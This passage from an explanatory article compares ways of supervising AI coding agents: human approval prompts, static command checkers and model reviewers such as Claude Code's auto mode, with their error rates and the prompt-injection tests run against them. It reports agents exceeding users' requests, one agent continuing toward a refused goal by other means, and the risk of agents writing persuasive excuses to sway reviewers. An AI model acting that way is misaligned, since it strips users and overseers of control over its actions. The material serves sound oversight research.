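An experiment with real people gives better evidence. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond the user's request. In the group that judged every action separately, 12 of 34 people let the assistant read recent bank transactions. Thirty let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although the task hadn't called for this.

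These participants weren't developers, but specialists disagree too, including the engineers who labelled programs for Lunghi and colleagues. A checker's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on who labelled the test cases, especially if many of them are doubtful.

### Why asking more often can be less safe

A cautious designer might send every doubtful action to a person. This uses up attention that the person may need for a dangerous command later on. Turan models this with a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first *C* reviews and then gradually gets worse:

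chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far. If *C* is 25, the chance falls to 60% by the 45th review and reaches its minimum of 20% by the 65th.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous. One guard sends the 25 most suspicious actions to a person, including eight of the dangerous ones. The person catches all eight, so two dangerous actions run. Another guard sends the person all 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. The person catches only five or six, so four or five dangerous actions run.

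Turan's simulation with the 125 actions gives a similar result. With *C* at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Both miss rates are high because the guard was weak and the actions were hard to judge.

Turan's simulation assumes that people tire, so it can't prove that they do. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, but even early in a session they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands, whereas the simulated reviewer is assumed to catch them all at that stage. If real developers start out that inattentive, reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to make them good reviewers.

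### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a model reviewer replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. A proposed action goes through these steps:

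1. The harness applies the user's permission rules. It sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command, because the reviewer would otherwise never receive the riskiest actions.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without review. The agent's file tools can also edit files inside the project without review.
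3. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including web requests, changes outside the project and shell commands that Claude Code doesn't recognize as read-only.
4. In the first stage, the reviewer gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs.
5. If the answer is yes, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

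The harness gives the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a bad action. It left out the tool output because an attacker's instructions usually arrive there. A separate check scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

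If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent asks to cancel job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool output can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or made it up. But the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and output. When Anthropic left out both of these and the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

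The reviewer's instructions include more than 20 default rules for blocking actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, turning off logging, and sending data to a service the user never mentioned. They also include guidance on interpreting consent, such as that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. Users can add exceptions and list the servers and services they trust.

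Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts from outside the conversation. It receives the project's current Git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before a push. The reviewer should also never approve certain actions, called "hard denies", even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside service. To go ahead with one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

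At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions have included at least one refusal. After repeated refusals, the harness stops the agent and escalates to a person.

The limit on refusals matters because an agent may keep pursuing the same goal by other means. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

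### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's first published error rates came from three sets of actions, with Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer:

| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

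The second stage releases most of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, but it also releases some dangerous ones. In a session with 300 harmless actions, it would reduce the number of false blocks from about 25 to about one.

The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

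In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified an action as destructive but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer counted this as permission for a forced push, which can overwrite the history of a shared project. Anthropic tried to correct such mistakes by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

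False alarms can still outnumber correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and these rates hold, 10,000 actions would lead to about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested the reviewer with invented attacks placed in records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response. In the tester study, the reviewer missed 11% of the commands. Neither of these newer results replaces the 17% figure, because Apollo used deliberate attacks and the tester study used clearly dangerous commands. Both are easier to judge than an agent that goes too far while trying to help.

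Anthropic has described auto mode as a big improvement for people who run an agent with no checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully review every action. The tester study doesn't contradict this, because it found that few testers were careful and did not establish that the reviewer is better than a careful person.

### Speed, repeatability, knowledge and manipulation

The three kinds of check have different strengths:

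| | Static check | Person | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Under a millisecond | Seconds, or hours if nobody is there | Up to a few seconds |
| Same answer each time | Yes | No | Usually, in clear cases |
| Access to the user's request | None | Full | The user's messages |
| Main way to mislead it | A command its rules don't cover | Too many prompts, or one that hides the effect | Persuasive or planted text |

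In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action took about 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. They read plain-language descriptions, and a long shell command would probably take longer to read. In *Shall We Approve?*, one model reviewer took about three seconds per command and a small safety model took 0.3 seconds. A static check is more than 100 times faster than either model, although both are fast enough for most work. If a person has to approve a command and is away, work can stop for the rest of the day.

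Yan also tested a model's consistency by having it classify 20 software tools by what they could do, ten times each. The labels stayed the same for the ten clear tools but varied for five of the ten difficult ones. A static check always gives the same answer for the same input, even when that answer is wrong. This makes its mistakes easier to fix, because a developer can reproduce them, change the rule and confirm that the new rule works.

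People and model reviewers can see the user's request, which is their biggest advantage over a static check. The user knows what they meant, but a model has to infer it from a few messages, and most of the mistakes Anthropic examined came from that inference.

An agent can't get past a static check by explaining itself, because explanations don't affect the result. A model reviewer reads ordinary language, so a misleading message could influence it. Trajectory Labs tested this risk for Anthropic in July 2026 by planting instructions in material that agents read. In auto mode, which uses a model reviewer, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded without the reviewer, so the test shows little about what the reviewer adds. In Codex, a model reviewer lowered the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

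### Why the percentages can't be ranked

No benchmark has tested a static check, a person and a model reviewer on the same actions, so nobody can rank them by comparing their published percentages. CARE, the static command checker, caught 76% of the dangerous commands in its main test, Anthropic's testers caught 14% and auto mode caught 83% of the overeager actions. Each figure comes from a different set of actions, which makes even the results for people hard to compare. Yan's participants, who read only 18 short descriptions in plain language, blocked 60% of the actions that went too far, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

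The tester study compares people with a model reviewer, and *Shall We Approve?* compares CARE with auto mode on two sets of tasks. The first set, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly causes harm, such as leaking a password. The second has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly damages a file. Each of these 102 tasks also has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. The table also includes the paper's own system, Caper, in which a model judges each command by what it did in a sandbox.

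| Check | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CARE and auto mode performed almost equally on SABER, and the small difference could be due to chance. Both failed to prevent most of the harm and reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% to 47.9% with CARE and 44.0% with auto mode.

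This comparison doesn't cleanly separate rules from a model, because CARE used its own model reviewer for unclear cases. Auto mode ran in a different harness from CARE, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its reviewer instead of an Anthropic model. The researchers also built the second set of tasks themselves, and those tasks suit a method that observes what a command does.

Still, the harmless twins help explain why both checks did badly on hidden damage. Each pair has the same request and command, so a check that judges the text has almost nothing to distinguish them. When Caper's model judged the commands without a report of their effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked only 1.0% of them. In these tasks, knowing what a command did helped more than judging it more strictly.

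### Dividing the work

A harness can use fixed rules for clear cases and leave the rest to a model or a person. Auto mode and Turan's guard both do this. In Turan's guard, rules score the obvious actions, a model scores the doubtful ones from 0 to 100, and everything above a threshold goes to a person. This saves time and money because the model doesn't judge obvious commands. Some refusals also no longer depend on a model's variable judgment or a person's attention.

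When two checks are combined, the result depends on which one can overrule the other. A second check that can only add refusals catches more dangerous commands but causes more false alarms. CARE's model reviewer and the second stage of auto mode can only release what the first check flagged, which reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous commands through. A designer can therefore let a model release commands that merely look suspicious, but not those on a short list that is always refused, such as a command to delete the home folder.

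Someone has to write the rules for a static check, and users may not want to decide in advance what to allow. In Yan's experiment, one group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted.

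This group blocked 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the request (40%), compared with 60% for people who judged every action and 54% for people who worked with a model reviewer. They approved two-thirds of the prompts about such actions, while the other groups approved fewer than half. The experiment doesn't explain why, but setting the rules may have made people feel protected, so they paid less attention to the prompts. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, and the difference from the group with the model reviewer wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

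In the group with the model reviewer, the model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. People then approved those seven 46% of the time. A reviewer that only refers risky actions to a person can't stop the ones that person approves. Auto mode avoids this by blocking an action first and involving the user only after repeated refusals.

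Current products tend to make users choose between answering many permission prompts and relying on a model whose decisions they can't easily inspect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found this pattern among five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 21 proposed permission systems they also surveyed, 12 required little effort from users and 12 enforced their policies without relying on a model's judgement, but none fully combined these two qualities with formally defined rules.

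A harness could also learn from a user's past approvals, as the system described in *Hedwig* (2026) does. In a test with a simulated developer who approved 95% of requests, the system stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans, but fixed signals, such as a change to security-sensitive files, still made it stop and ask. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference. Without fixed signals, a tired user could teach the system to stop asking about dangerous actions.

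Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. They are more likely to review carefully if prompts asking for approval are rare and state what the command will do. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action, and how. Caper's report on a command's effects could supply some of this information, but the Caper researchers gave it only to a model and didn't test whether it would help people make better decisions.
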